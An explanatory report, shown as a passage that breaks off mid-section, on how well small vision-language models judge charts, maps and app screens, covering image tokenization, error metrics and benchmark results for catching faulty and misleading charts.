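# Small vision-language models as judges of charts, maps and screens: what they catch, what they flag wrongly and where they fail

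## What is a small visual judge, and how are its mistakes counted?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. A VLM can act as a judge of charts, maps or app screens drawn by a program. The judge receives the picture and a question, such as whether anything in it is wrong. A fault is anything the judge should report, such as an axis label that runs off the edge, two map symbols on top of each other, or one square button in a row of round ones. An image without faults is clean, and the judge should report nothing for it.

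Software can draw a bad picture without raising an error. For example, a plotting script may run to the end but put the legend over the bars. Comparing the script with a correct one is of limited help because, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues observe in *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), different programs can draw the same chart and a small change in code can ruin one. Someone or something therefore has to look at the picture itself. A person spots many such faults at a glance, but a small model running on one graphics card can look at ten thousand screens a night, which is more than a person can manage.

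### From pixels to a verdict

The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a model with three parts: a vision encoder, a merger and a large language model. Before any of these runs, ordinary image software resizes the picture and cuts it into square patches, 16 pixels on a side in this model. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers describing its content and, to some extent, its surroundings. The merger then combines each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token. Tokens are the units the language model processes. A text token stands for a word or part of a word, and a visual token is a fixed-length list of numbers (4,096 in the 8-billion-parameter version).

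One visual token of Qwen3-VL covers 32 by 32 pixels. *VTCBench* (2025) gives the number of tokens as height times width in pixels, divided by 16 × 16 × 4, so a square image 896 pixels on a side takes 784 tokens.

InternVL3.5, a model family from Shanghai AI Laboratory, instead cuts the image into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels. *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?* (2026) describes the procedure for the preceding version, InternVL3. The software chooses the grid of at most twelve tiles whose proportions are closest to the image's, stretches the image to fill that grid, and splits it. If there is more than one tile, it adds a small copy of the whole image. The stretching can make a circle on a wide dashboard slightly oval before it reaches the encoder. The patches are 14 pixels wide, according to the model settings in *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought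 Reasoning* (2026), so each tile holds 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches, which the model compresses to 256 tokens. Twelve tiles and the small copy come to 3,328 tokens.

The two designs respond differently to a larger image. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, gave both model families the same images at several sizes. When they raised the longer edge from 224 to 2,048 pixels, InternVL's tile count stayed the same for 70% of the questions, because an image's shape determines the grid and its size only breaks ties. The Qwen models' token count rose between 34-fold and 88-fold. Exporting a chart at double resolution may therefore give a Qwen judge much more to work with but add almost nothing for an InternVL judge.

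Each token takes computing time to process, so in practice the number of tokens per image is limited, and the software shrinks any image that exceeds the limit. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) gives the example of an architectural drawing of 11,236 by 7,698 pixels. To fit within 2,500 tokens, each covering a square 32 pixels wide, the drawing shrinks to about a sixth of its width. A symbol 74 pixels wide is then about 13 pixels wide, or 40% of the width of one token. A fault of that size may be obvious to anyone who opens the original file, but the language model receives hardly any of its detail.

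The language model takes the visual tokens and the prompt as one sequence and writes its answer one token at a time. As *InternVL3.5* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes, the model is trained largely to predict the next token, and the penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct one. At each step, the model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Under greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token.

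Anyone who runs the model themselves can use those probabilities to calculate its confidence in a verdict. Suppose that, at the point where the verdict comes, the model gives "faulty" a probability of 0.60 and "clean" 0.30, with the rest spread over other words. The written verdict is "faulty", and its confidence is 0.60 divided by the two permitted answers' total of 0.90, or 0.67. A user can then keep only reports above some threshold, such as 0.9. Zhao and colleagues read option probabilities in this way for 26 Qwen and InternVL models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, some of them well above the small range. The most probable option matched the written answer in 96.6% of about 537,000 records. They treat this confidence only as a relative measure and do not assume that it is calibrated, which would mean that nine in ten verdicts with confidence 0.9 are right.

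### What counts as small, and why people use it

In this report, a small model is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, and has at most about 10 billion of them, so it can run on a single graphics processor (GPU). Typical examples are Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B. Qwen's download page for Qwen3.5-9B lists 19.3 gigabytes of files under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The size limit is a convention, and *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) reserves "tiny" for models of 2 billion parameters or fewer. Some newer models meant for local use exceed the 10 billion limit. *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (TechNode, December 2026) reports on one with 35 billion parameters. The "A3B" in its name conventionally means that it activates only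 about 3 billion of them for any one token, which saves computation, but the machine still has to store all 35 billion.

Most of a small VLM's parameters are in its language model. In InternVL3.5-8B, the vision encoder accounts for 0.3 billion of the 8.5 billion parameters. The 1B and 14B versions use the same encoder with smaller and larger language models. The 38B version is the smallest dense model in the family with a larger encoder, which has 5.5 billion parameters.

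Cost is the most common argument for these models. *ScreenProof* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates that its specially trained version of Qwen3.5-9B costs about $0.04 per 1,000 screens and takes one second per screen, compared with $4.42 and 6.1 seconds for Google's commercial Gemini 4 Argon, assuming a GPU costs $2 an hour. Small models are not always faster, though. In the same comparison, InternVL3.5-8B, used as released, took over seven seconds per screen on a GPU with less memory.

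Privacy can matter more than price. Laskar and colleagues point to companies that will not send proprietary charts to an outside provider. A company that runs the model on its own machine does not have to send them.

The remaining advantage is that a downloaded model doesn't change. For example, the main experiments in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) all run on one numbered revision of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which anyone can download to repeat them. A commercial provider can update or withdraw a model, and any error rate that a user measured on the old version is then out of date. This matters a lot for a judge because its verdicts mean little without error rates, and those rates are specific to one version, one prompt and one kind of image.

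### Ways to ask for a verdict

The simplest request is accept or reject. Each answer sorts one image into one of two piles, and the error rates follow directly.

A scoring judge gives each image a number, often from 1 to 5, and somebody must decide which scores count as a rejection. If the cutoff is "below 3", the judge will flag fewer faulty images, and fewer clean ones, than if it is "below 4", so the judge has separate error rates for each cutoff.

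A judge can also choose between two images, which is useful when a program has drawn several versions of a chart and needs the best one. The chosen image may still be faulty, because both may be. If every test pair is built so that one image is worse, the test also can't measure false alarms. Because the order of the images can affect the choice, Wu and colleagues show each pair twice, with the images swapped, and count a choice as correct only if the judge picks the better chart both times. Under that rule, a judge that guesses independently at random each time scores 25%, and one that always picks the first image scores zero. Each would score about 50% on an ordinary test that shows each pair once.

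The most demanding task is to list the faults and draw a box around each faulty element. Sun and colleagues count a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover, and they match each box to at most one fault. If a judge notices that a screen is faulty but boxes the wrong button, this is therefore counted as both a miss and a false report, whereas a count by images would have credited it with a detection. Nobody can list all the places where a judge rightly drew no box, so testers measure false alarms per clean image even when they count detections per fault.

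Any of these requests can include a reference image, a correct version for comparison. When a program tries to reproduce an existing chart, the original is the reference, and the judge only has to find differences. A newly generated screen usually has no reference, so the judge must rely on general knowledge of what looks wrong or on the rest of the picture. For example, one square button among five round ones is suspect whatever the designer intended.

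Laskar and colleagues also use scoring and pairwise choice, each with and without a reference, but their judges grade written answers about charts and presume the chart itself is correct. A model may grade answers well and still overlook a missing axis, so such results give little evidence of how well it inspects charts.

### Counting the mistakes

In this report, "positive" means that the judge flags an image as faulty. Every accept-or-reject verdict is therefore a true positive (TP, a faulty image flagged), a false negative (FN, a faulty image passed), a false positive (FP, a clean image flagged) or a true negative (TN, a clean image passed). The detection rate is the share of faulty images that the judge flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean images that it flags. The base rate is the share of all images that are faulty, and it does not depend on the judge.

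Suppose 50 images in a batch of 1,000 are faulty. A judge with an 80% detection rate and a 20% false alarm rate flags 40 of the 50 faulty images and 190 of the 950 clean ones. It passes the other 10 faulty images and 760 clean ones. The table compares this judge with one that flags every image.

| Measure | Formula | The 80%/20% judge | A judge that flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / all images | 5% | 5% |
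| Detection rate (recall) | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 100% |
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 20% | 100% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 17% | 5% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all images | 80% | 5% |
| Balanced accuracy | (detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2 | 80% | 50% |

Precision is the share of the judge's reports that are right, here 40 out of 230. About five reports in six are wrong, from a judge that gives the correct verdict on four images in five. Nothing has gone amiss in the arithmetic. Clean images outnumber faulty ones nineteen to one, so even a modest rate of error on them swamps the true reports. For a base rate b, detection rate D and false alarm rate F,

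precision = bD / (bD + (1 − b)F).

The same judge has a precision of 80% when half the images in a batch are faulty, but about 4% when only 1% are. Test sets are often close to half faulty, so precision measured on one can be badly misleading about a production line where faults are rare. For half of the reports in the earlier example to be right, the judge would have to cut its false alarm rate from 20% to about 4% without missing any more faults.

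Whether 17% is too low depends on what happens to the flagged images. A reviewer who opens only those 230 images finds 40 faults, whereas a random 230 would contain 11 or 12 on average. Of the images the judge passed, 1.3% are faulty, compared with 5% of all the images. This is a real help if missing ten faults is acceptable. But if each flag triggers an automatic repair, the program will alter 190 images that had nothing wrong with them.

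F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only when both are high. It excludes true negatives and, like precision, changes with the base rate. Balanced accuracy averages the judge's accuracy on faulty images and on clean ones, so it does not depend on the base rate. The 80%/20% judge scores 80% on any mixture. However, balanced accuracy does not show how many reports will be wrong. Plain accuracy is the least helpful of these measures when faults are rare, since a judge that never flags anything would score 95% on this batch.

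A judge that flags every image detects every fault but is useless, because the reviewer still has all 1,000 images to open. The odds form of the precision formula shows why. After a report, the odds that an image is faulty are the prior odds multiplied by D/F. For the 80%/20% judge, D/F is 4, so a report raises the odds from 1:19 to 4:19. For the judge that flags everything, or any judge that flags faulty and clean images equally often, D/F is 1, so a report leaves the odds unchanged.

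F1 can hide this. On a test set where half the images are faulty, flagging every image earns an F1 of 0.67. Sun and colleagues report that figure beside their results on one such set of Android screenshots, where a judge with an F1 of 0.65 would score lower than one that flagged everything.

Papers also differ in which verdict they call positive. Wu and colleagues count "accept" as positive, so their specificity, TN / (TN + FP), is the detection rate as defined here, and the false alarm rate is one minus their recall. Their precision and F1 measure how well a model identifies good charts, so both need recalculating from the counts to measure how well it identifies faulty ones. In their test on reproduced charts, 159 of 315 are faulty. The open model Molmo rejects all 315 and DeepSeek-VL accepts all 315, which gives both an accuracy near 50%. Molmo's published F1 is zero, but when "faulty"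 is the positive verdict, its F1 is 0.67 and DeepSeek-VL's is zero.

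## How many faulty charts do small models let through?

DeepSeek-VL accepts every copied chart and Molmo rejects every one. Most small models are less extreme but, like DeepSeek-VL, accept too many faulty charts. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B 159 faulty copies of charts, each next to its original, it accepted 102.

Such mistakes can spread, because developers use judges to train programs that draw charts. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) trains such a program partly with automatic rules that check chart type, layout, text and colour. A chart with overlapping text can still get full marks from these rules, so the method adds a score from Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model that compares the drawn chart with the original. If that model also misses the overlap, the program gets full marks for a bad chart and learns to draw more like it.

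### Accept or reject

Wu and colleagues use 650 accept-or-reject cases. In 315, a model such as Gemini-3-Pro or GPT-5.2 tried to reproduce a chart from its picture, and in the other 335, a model tried to edit a chart as instructed, for example by moving the legend. Five experts labelled the results, accepting a copy only if it was faithful to the original and an edit only if it followed the instruction and changed nothing else.

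The judge sees the original, the result and the instruction, if there is one. The reproduction prompt includes instructions to be strict and to reject any copy with a visual defect, and it specifically mentions overlapping text and hidden data. Models that accept faulty copies do so despite these instructions.

The table converts the published figures so that "faulty" is the positive verdict. Cells are blank where the published accuracy differs by more than half a point from the accuracy implied by the other figures. GLM-4V is absent because both of its rows fail this check. The last column shows results from a separate test in which the judge picks the better of two charts.

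| Model | Faulty copies caught | Good copies flagged | Faulty edits caught | Good edits flagged | Pairs right in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.9% | 6.4% | 50.0% | 17.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7% | 4.5% | 58.7% | 43.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 6.3% | 0.6% | 14.5% | 6.1% | 14.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 43.4% | 12.3% | 36.6% | 19.0% | 17.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 5.7% | 0.0% | 41.9% | 27.6% | 16.2% |
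| MiMo-VL-SFT, reasoning on | 66.7% | 21.2% | 34.7% | 3.7% | 46.0% |
| MiMo-VL-SFT, reasoning off | 99.4% | 96.1% | 73.8% | 39.9% | 45.3% |
| MiMo-VL-RL, reasoning on | 71.7% | 28.2% | | | 27.7% |
| MiMo-VL-RL, reasoning off | 98.7% | 87.8% | 54.6% | 20.9% | 41.4% |
| LLaVA-Critic-R1 | 9.4% | 1.9% | 32.6% | 22.7% | 7.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL-7B | 27.0% | 2.6% | 34.9% | 21.5% | 5.3% |
| Molmo2 | 51.6% | 34.0% | 18.6% | 15.3% | 24.8% |
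| Molmo | 100.0% | 100.0% | 82.0% | 76.1% | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.0% | 0.0% | | | 0.2% |
| Kimi-VL (16 billion parameters) | 4.4% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro (commercial) | 57.9% | 6.4% | 64.0% | 4.9% | 95.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemini-3-Pro each flag 10 of the 156 good copies, but Gemini-3-Pro catches 57.9% of the faulty ones and Qwen3-VL-8B only 35.9%. Gemini-3-Pro is therefore better at telling good copies from faulty ones, not just stricter, although it still lets through 67 of the 159 faulty copies.

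People do much better on these cases. Ten computer science undergraduates agreed with the experts on 95.6% of the copies and 89.3% of the edits, compared with 64.4% and 66.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A careful non-expert can therefore see most of the faults.

When it reasons before answering, MiMo-VL-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, catches more faulty copies than Gemini-3-Pro, but it also flags about one good copy in five. Its accuracy of 72.7% is close to Gemini-3-Pro's 75.6%, but its flags are weaker evidence of a fault. A flag from MiMo-VL-SFT multiplies the odds that a copy is faulty by 3.2, compared with 5.6 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 9.0 for Gemini-3-Pro. Someone willing to check many good charts might still prefer MiMo-VL-SFT.

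Kimi-VL accepts nearly everything. It catches 7 faulty copies and 5 faulty edits, and flags no good charts. It has 16 billion parameters, about 3 billion active at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct* page, so it exceeds the size limit for a small model.

Newer models catch more faulty copies than their predecessors. InternVL's detection rate rose from 5.7% to 43.4% between versions 2.5 and 3.5, and Qwen's rose from 6.3% to 35.9% over three generations. The test includes no small model released after December 2025, so the newest ones may do better. It also has only 159 faulty copies, so small gaps in the table mean little. For example, the margin of error on Qwen3-VL-8B's detection rate is about 7 points either way, which is too wide to rank it against InternVL3.5-8B.

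About half the test cases are faulty, but the share can be much higher when a program copies charts. Wu and colleagues drew a random sample of 200 first attempts by four commercial models. Of these, 14 produced no picture, 159 had at least one fault and only 27 were correct. If Qwen3-VL-8B had inspected the 186 pictures and made errors at the rates in the table, it would have accepted about 102 faulty charts and 25 good ones. That means 80% of the accepted charts would be faulty, compared with 85% before the inspection. Gemini-3-Pro would have brought the share down to 73%. Real detection rates could be higher, since most of the faulty pictures had more than one kind of fault and the judge needs to notice only one. But on these figures, a small model's acceptance is hardly any evidence that a copied chart is correct.

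Rejections are less reliable when faults are rare. If 5% of charts were faulty, only about 23% of the charts Qwen3-VL-8B rejected would actually be faulty.

### What the judges overlook

Wu and colleagues describe three kinds of failure in their case studies. First, the judge assesses readability poorly, preferring a chart with explicit labels even though the labels overlap. Second, it overlooks flaws, as when it accepts a copy with missing data and a cluttered layout. Third, when checking an edited chart, it confirms that the requested change is there but misses damage to the rest of the chart.

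The detailed examples come from larger and commercial models. Gemini-3-Pro accepted a chart whose legend was in the top left corner, as requested, but covered a bar and some labels. Qwen3-VL-32B accepted labels that should have been bold but were not. Seed1.6-VL, a commercial model, accepted a line with six data points when the original had five.

The judges' written reasons don't reliably protect users from wrong verdicts. InternVL3.5-38B accepted a chart in which two violin plots overlapped badly, and wrote that there were "No defects like text overlapping or occlusion." The prompt names both defects, so the model may have done little more than repeat the checklist with a favourable answer. A user who read only this explanation would think the model had checked the chart.

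A judge can also reject a chart without identifying what is wrong with it. In *Visual-ERM*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) asked models to list the differences between an original picture and a flawed copy, with the type, location and severity of each. Another language model compared these lists with reference lists that human reviewers had checked. On 595 chart pairs, the F1 scores out of 100 were 2.5 for InternVL3.5-8B, 3.3 for Qwen3-VL-8B and 3.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, while the far larger Qwen3-VL-235B scored 28.0. Looser matching raised none of the three smaller models above 6, so wording alone does not explain their low scores.

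These scores look much worse than the accept-or-reject results, partly because the task is harder. The charts have 2.3 listed differences on average, and a vague or misplaced description counts as an error even if the judge correctly noticed that something was wrong. Size is not the only obstacle, since a version of Qwen3-VL-8B scored 39.9 after training for this task. The commercial model GPT-5-mini wrote its training labels and helped draft the test labels, which may have given the trained model some advantage.

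### Picking the better chart

For the pair test, Wu and colleagues used Gemini-3-Pro to add one fault at a time to the code of good charts. Five experts discarded pairs that were ambiguous or had several faults, leaving 1,003 of 5,180. A judge gets credit for a pair only if it is right in both orders, so random guessing scores 25%.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 4.9%. Guessing independently each time would score about five times as high, so failure to see the difference between the charts can't fully explain the result. A judge that scores this low must either prefer the worse chart fairly consistently or keep choosing the same position after the swap. The recorded choices of similar models suggest that position is the cause. DeepSeek-VL chose the first image 99.9% of the time, while ThinkLite-VL-7B and LLaVA-Critic-R1, both built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, strongly favoured the second image.

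A test that showed each pair once would hide this. Suppose a judge recognises the better chart in 5% of pairs and otherwise always picks the second image. If the better chart is equally often first and second, the judge scores 52.5%, which looks like guessing. Anyone who uses a small model to choose between two drafts should therefore ask twice, swapping the order, and disregard the choice if it changes.

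Some scores are also low because models that reason at length often reached the limit of 1,024 tokens before giving a verdict. MiMo-VL-RL scored 27.7% but gave no readable verdict in 61.8% of its responses. It can therefore have answered both times on at most 38% of the pairs, and it must have been right on at least about 70% of those, though they may well have been the easier ones. With reasoning off, it always gave a readable verdict and its score rose to 41.4%. InternVL3.5-8B gave no readable verdict in 46.4% of its responses, and the same calculation gives a much lower minimum of about 30% right on the pairs it answered both times.

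Gemini-3-Pro's 95.0% may be slightly inflated because it was judging faults it had written itself, but it still scored far above the best small model. Qwen3-VL-32B, from the same family as Qwen3-VL-8B, reached 68.9%.

The seven kinds of fault differ a lot in difficulty:

| Fault added to one chart of the pair | Average of all 26 models | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical axis stops below the highest value | 27.7% | 29.8% | 92.9% |
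| Chart squashed or squeezed | 28.9% | 35.2% | 89.0% |
| Lines or markers too heavy or too faint | 30.6% | 33.0% | 98.9% |
| Legend, title or subplots badly placed | 35.7% | 57.8% | 90.9% |
| Text overlaps or is hard to read | 36.3% | 41.4% | 96.2% |
| Data series missing, though still in the legend | 38.6% | 35.4% | 98.8% |
| Colours too similar, too pale or misleading | 49.2% | 48.7% | 98.3% |

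An axis that stops too low is the hardest fault to catch on average. It is also one of the more serious, because it cuts off the highest values and a reader can't tell how high they go. Perhaps models miss it because the chart still looks tidy, with nothing overlapping and no gap where something should be.

Whether a chart looks squashed or its lines look clumsy is partly a matter of taste. The undergraduates agreed with the experts on only 65% of the pairs that differed in line and marker style, and on 67% of those that differed in colour. Wu and colleagues attribute this to tired students overlooking small flaws. But the students could also answer that both charts were good or both bad, and some who did may have seen the differences and judged the charts equal. A model's low score on style is therefore weaker evidence that it fails to see flaws than a low score on missing data.

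Scores also vary by chart type. The models average 26.6% on three-dimensional charts, the hardest type, and 29.0% on ordinary line charts, the next hardest. Qwen3-VL-8B gets 55.1% of the bar chart pairs right but only 20.0% of the line chart pairs, so a user who tried it on a few bar charts would greatly overestimate its accuracy on line charts.

### Reasoning and leniency

Xiaomi's *MiMo-VL-7B-SFT-2508* page explains that a short command at the end of the prompt turns off the model's reasoning, so that it answers directly. MiMo-VL-SFT accepts 176 of the 315 copied charts with reasoning on, but only 7 with it off. Without reasoning, it catches 158 of the 159 faulty copies, but it also rejects 150 of the 156 good ones.

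On the pair test, the same model scores 46.0% with reasoning and 45.3% without. Reasoning therefore hardly changes its ability to tell a better chart from a worse one, but greatly changes how often it accepts a chart. The effect is smaller on edits, where turning reasoning off raises the detection rate from 34.7% to 73.8% and the false alarm rate from 3.7% to 39.9%. Error rates measured in one mode therefore can't be used for the other.

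Wu and colleagues also find that reinforcement learning, which scores a model's answers and trains it to give more like the high-scoring ones, can make judges more lenient. LLaVA-Critic-R1 is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained this way and meant to be a better judge. It accepts 72.2% of edited charts, compared with 48.7% for the original model. It catches 32.6% of faulty edits, down from 58.7%, and wrongly flags 22.7% of good ones, down from 43.6%. A flag from either model is weak evidence of a fault, because both flag faulty edits only about 1.4 times as often as good ones.

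The training data may explain why it did not help. *LLaVA-Critic-R1* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes about 40,000 examples, each with a natural image, a question about it and two written answers. The model earned most of its reward by picking the answer that a person or a GPT model had preferred. This training raised its average on two general tests of visual judges from 61.3 to 68.1 and slightly improved its answers to questions about charts. No example required it to judge whether the picture itself was faulty. A good score on a general test for judges does not show how well a model inspects charts.

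The pattern has exceptions. With reasoning off, the reinforcement-trained version of MiMo-VL is more lenient than the earlier version on both tasks. With reasoning on, it is stricter on copied charts, catching 71.7% of the faulty ones compared with the earlier version's 66.7%, and flagging 28.2% of the good ones compared with 21.2%. Reinforcement learning evidently does not make all judges stricter or all judges more lenient, and its effect probably depends on what the training rewarded.

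Leniency also appears outside charts. *OSReward* (2026) finds that judges of computer-use agents wrongly accept failed tasks about three times as often as they wrongly reject successful ones. On app screens, though, small models often report faults that are not there.

### Voting and worked examples

One simple remedy is to ask the same judge several times and take the majority verdict. Wu and colleagues tried up to nine runs, with more randomness in the answers than in the main test. GPT-5.2 improved moderately on edits, and Gemini-3-Pro improved more clearly on copies. Most of the open models improved little or got slightly worse. The smallest open model in this experiment has 32 billion parameters, so small models were not tested directly, but there is little reason to expect them to do better.

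Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces errors only on charts that the judge gets right more often than not. Voting makes errors more likely on charts that the judge usually gets wrong. If a judge accepts a faulty chart in 64% of single runs, and the runs are independent, a majority of nine runs will accept it 81% of the time.

The same team also put four worked examples in the prompt for edited charts. The detection rate rose from 64.0% to 84.3% for Gemini-3-Pro and from 69.6% to 82.5% for GPT-5.2. It rose by only about 4 points for Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B, and fell from 32.6% to 32.0% for LLaVA-Critic-R1, the one small model in the trial. The published results do not include false alarm rates with the examples, so some of the gain may come from models rejecting more charts, faulty or not.

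In a final experiment, five models took turns as the critic in METAL, a system that draws a chart, collects feedback and revises the chart. Over 100 charts, feedback from Gemini-3-Pro raised the average quality score by 7.3 points, while feedback from GPT-5.2, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B raised it by about 2 points each. Feedback from LLaVA-Critic-R1, again the only small model, lowered the score by 1.4 points. The models' scores on the pair test predict these gains fairly well, with a correlation of 0.86. But that figure depends on the best and worst of only five models, and among the middle three a higher pair score did not reliably mean a larger gain.

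## Can they spot charts that mislead or break drawing rules?

A chart can mislead even when it looks exactly as its designer intended. One chart of opinion on Brexit starts its vertical axis at 36%, which exaggerates the gap between the two camps. It has no overlapping or missing elements, so a judge that looks only for such faults will accept it. To catch the problem, the judge has to read the axis and work out how the drawing distorts the numbers.

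Small models are bad at spotting misleading charts. On the largest open collection of real misleading charts, both small models in the published comparison flagged clean charts slightly more often than misleading ones. Small models are better at checking simple drawing rules, such as whether an axis has a label, but only if the question is specific enough.

### Misleading charts from the web

The Brexit chart comes from Misviz, a set of 2,604 real charts that Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025) present in *Is this chart lying to me?* The misleading charts come from the website WTF Visualizations, the Reddit forum r/dataisugly and an earlier research collection. The clean ones come from r/dataisbeautiful, where people share charts they admire. Paid annotators with PhDs checked that these were not misleading.

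The labels cover twelve kinds of misleading design. The most common is "misrepresentation", where the drawn sizes don't match the printed values, as when the bar for 20 is taller than the bar for 25. It affects almost half of the misleading charts. Next come 3D effects and axes that don't start at zero. The others are:

- pie charts whose slices are not parts of one whole
- bins of unequal size
- evenly spaced ticks with unevenly spaced values
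- maps that cut a continuous quantity into a few colours
- two vertical axes with different scales
- line charts of unordered categories
- items out of order
- inverted axes
- axis ranges that are too wide or too narrow

Each model received a chart and the twelve definitions, and had to list up to three problems or answer "no misleader". The table covers the 2,077 test charts, of which 1,441 are misleading. The false alarm rates were calculated from the published precision and recall. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite is absent because its published figures contradict each other.

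| Judge | Misleading charts caught | Clean charts flagged | Precision | Accuracy | Problems named exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.5% | 39% | 66.1% | 41.9% | 5.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 86.8% | 90% | 68.5% | 63.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (larger) | 95.9% | 77% | 73.9% | 73.7% | 4.8% |
| InternVL3-38B (larger) | 59.4% | 41% | 76.5% | 59.2% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (larger) | 86.5% | 60% | 76.6% | 72.3% | 26.5% |
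| InternVL3-78B (larger) | 67.8% | 72% | 68.1% | 55.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-4.1 (commercial) | 94.3% | 39% | 84.5% | 84.1% | 53.6% |
| o3 (commercial) | 90.1% | 32% | 86.6% | 83.5% | 58.8% |
| Rule-based checker | 20.4% | 27% | 63.1% | 36.5% | 6.6% |
| Trained classifier, picture only | 88.3% | 71% | 73.7% | 70.1% | 11.1% |
| Trained classifier, picture and axes | 92.0% | 71% | 74.6% | 72.8% | 12.3% |
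| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 69.4% | 69.4% | |

InternVL3-8B has a detection rate of 86.8%, but it also flags 90% of the clean charts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B flags far fewer charts but is no better at telling flawed charts from clean ones. A flag from either model is, if anything, weak evidence that the chart is clean. This may be because charts on r/dataisbeautiful tend to be elaborate, which gives a model more to flag.

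Larger open models do a little better, but not consistently: InternVL3's 38B version is better at telling misleading charts from clean ones than its 78B version. The commercial models do clearly better than the open ones, but o3 still flags almost a third of the clean charts. If 5% of charts were misleading, only about 13% of the charts it flagged would be misleading.

The last column shows how often a judge names exactly the right problems in a misleading chart. No open model reaches 30%. A judge that always answered "misrepresentation" would get at least 32%, because that many of the misleading charts have only this problem. Some disagreement is unavoidable, since the human annotators agreed only moderately on these labels. But a designer who relied on an open model's explanation would usually try to fix the wrong thing.

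Tonglet and colleagues also manually checked 30 of the mistakes GPT-4.1 made on the real charts. In 14, the model misapplied a definition, for example by reporting two vertical axes because the chart had two lines. In 10, it misjudged the size of bars or slices. They did not repeat this check for the small models.

Reliability also varies by type of problem. The same team used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to label another collection of charts and checked ten charts for each label. The model was right about 3D effects in all ten and about uneven ticks in nine. It was right about cut-off axes in only two and about misused line charts in none.

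Newer commercial models have this problem too. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. All three did better than people on an adapted test of chart reading, but they struggled to say whether a chart was misleading when the prompt gave no hints. How well a model answers questions about charts is therefore a poor guide to how well it will judge them.

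### Rules that read the axes

A program can detect some of these problems without visual judgement. If it has the tick values of an axis, it can check whether they start at zero, run in the usual direction and rise in equal steps. Software that applies such rules is called a linter, after the tools that check program code.

To test a linter, Tonglet and colleagues drew a second set of 57,665 charts from real data tables, using the plotting library Matplotlib. For charts with axes, they saved a small table that lists each tick's order, axis, label and position. The linter applies one rule to this table for each of six problems: cut-off axes, inverted axes, double axes, uneven ticks, uneven bins and dates out of order. These six problems account for about two thirds of the misleading charts in the set.

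Given the true axis tables, the linter catches 52.2% of the misleading synthetic charts and flags fewer than 1% of the clean ones. When DePlot, a chart-reading model fine-tuned for this task, extracts the axis tables from the images instead, the linter catches 50.3% of the misleading charts and flags about 1% of the clean ones. Qwen2.5-VL-7B catches 52.9% but flags about 43% of the clean charts.

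On the real charts, the linter's detection rate drops to 20.4% and its false alarm rate rises to 27%. The rules are the same, but DePlot was trained to read axes on Matplotlib charts and often misreads the more varied ones on the web. Anyone who has the plotting code can take the axis values directly from it instead.

The low false alarm rate on synthetic charts may be slightly optimistic, since the team tuned the rules on charts of the same kind. The rules are also crude. One treats any vertical axis that starts above zero as cut off, but Misviz includes a global temperature chart with the opposite problem, an axis range so wide that the warming trend looks flat.

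The trained classifiers also do poorly on real charts. They identify the exact problem in 68% to 70% of misleading charts in the synthetic set, which they were trained on, but in only 11% to 12% of misleading real charts. They also flag most of the clean charts in both sets.

A language model is not a good substitute for a linter, even when it is given the chart's code. Sinnona, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Principles?*, used 57 rules from Draco, a system that expresses advice on chart design as logical constraints. They generated 2,000 charts that broke these rules 12,858 times in total. Each model received the rules in plain English, the chart's full specification and up to 50 rows of data. The correct answers came from Draco's rules, so the experiment measures how closely a model can match Draco.

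Gemma-3-12B, slightly too large to count as small here, had an average F1 of 0.32 across the rules, with or without the picture. The commercial Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 0.68 without the picture and 0.72 with it. The older Llama-3.1-8B, which can't take images, scored 0.20. But when Gemini-2.5-Flash was told which rule a chart had broken, it fixed that violation 94.3% of the time. It would make sense to use the rules to find problems and the model to fix them.

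### Missing labels, ticks and legends

A diagram can also break drawing rules by leaving something out, which is common in scientific papers. *Evaluating Compliance with Visualization Guidelines in Diagrams for Scientific Publications* (Rückert, Bloch and Friedrich, 2025) uses 1,010 diagrams from a dataset of figures in open-access biomedical papers. The sample roughly follows the dataset's mix of diagram types, with at least 30 of each included type.

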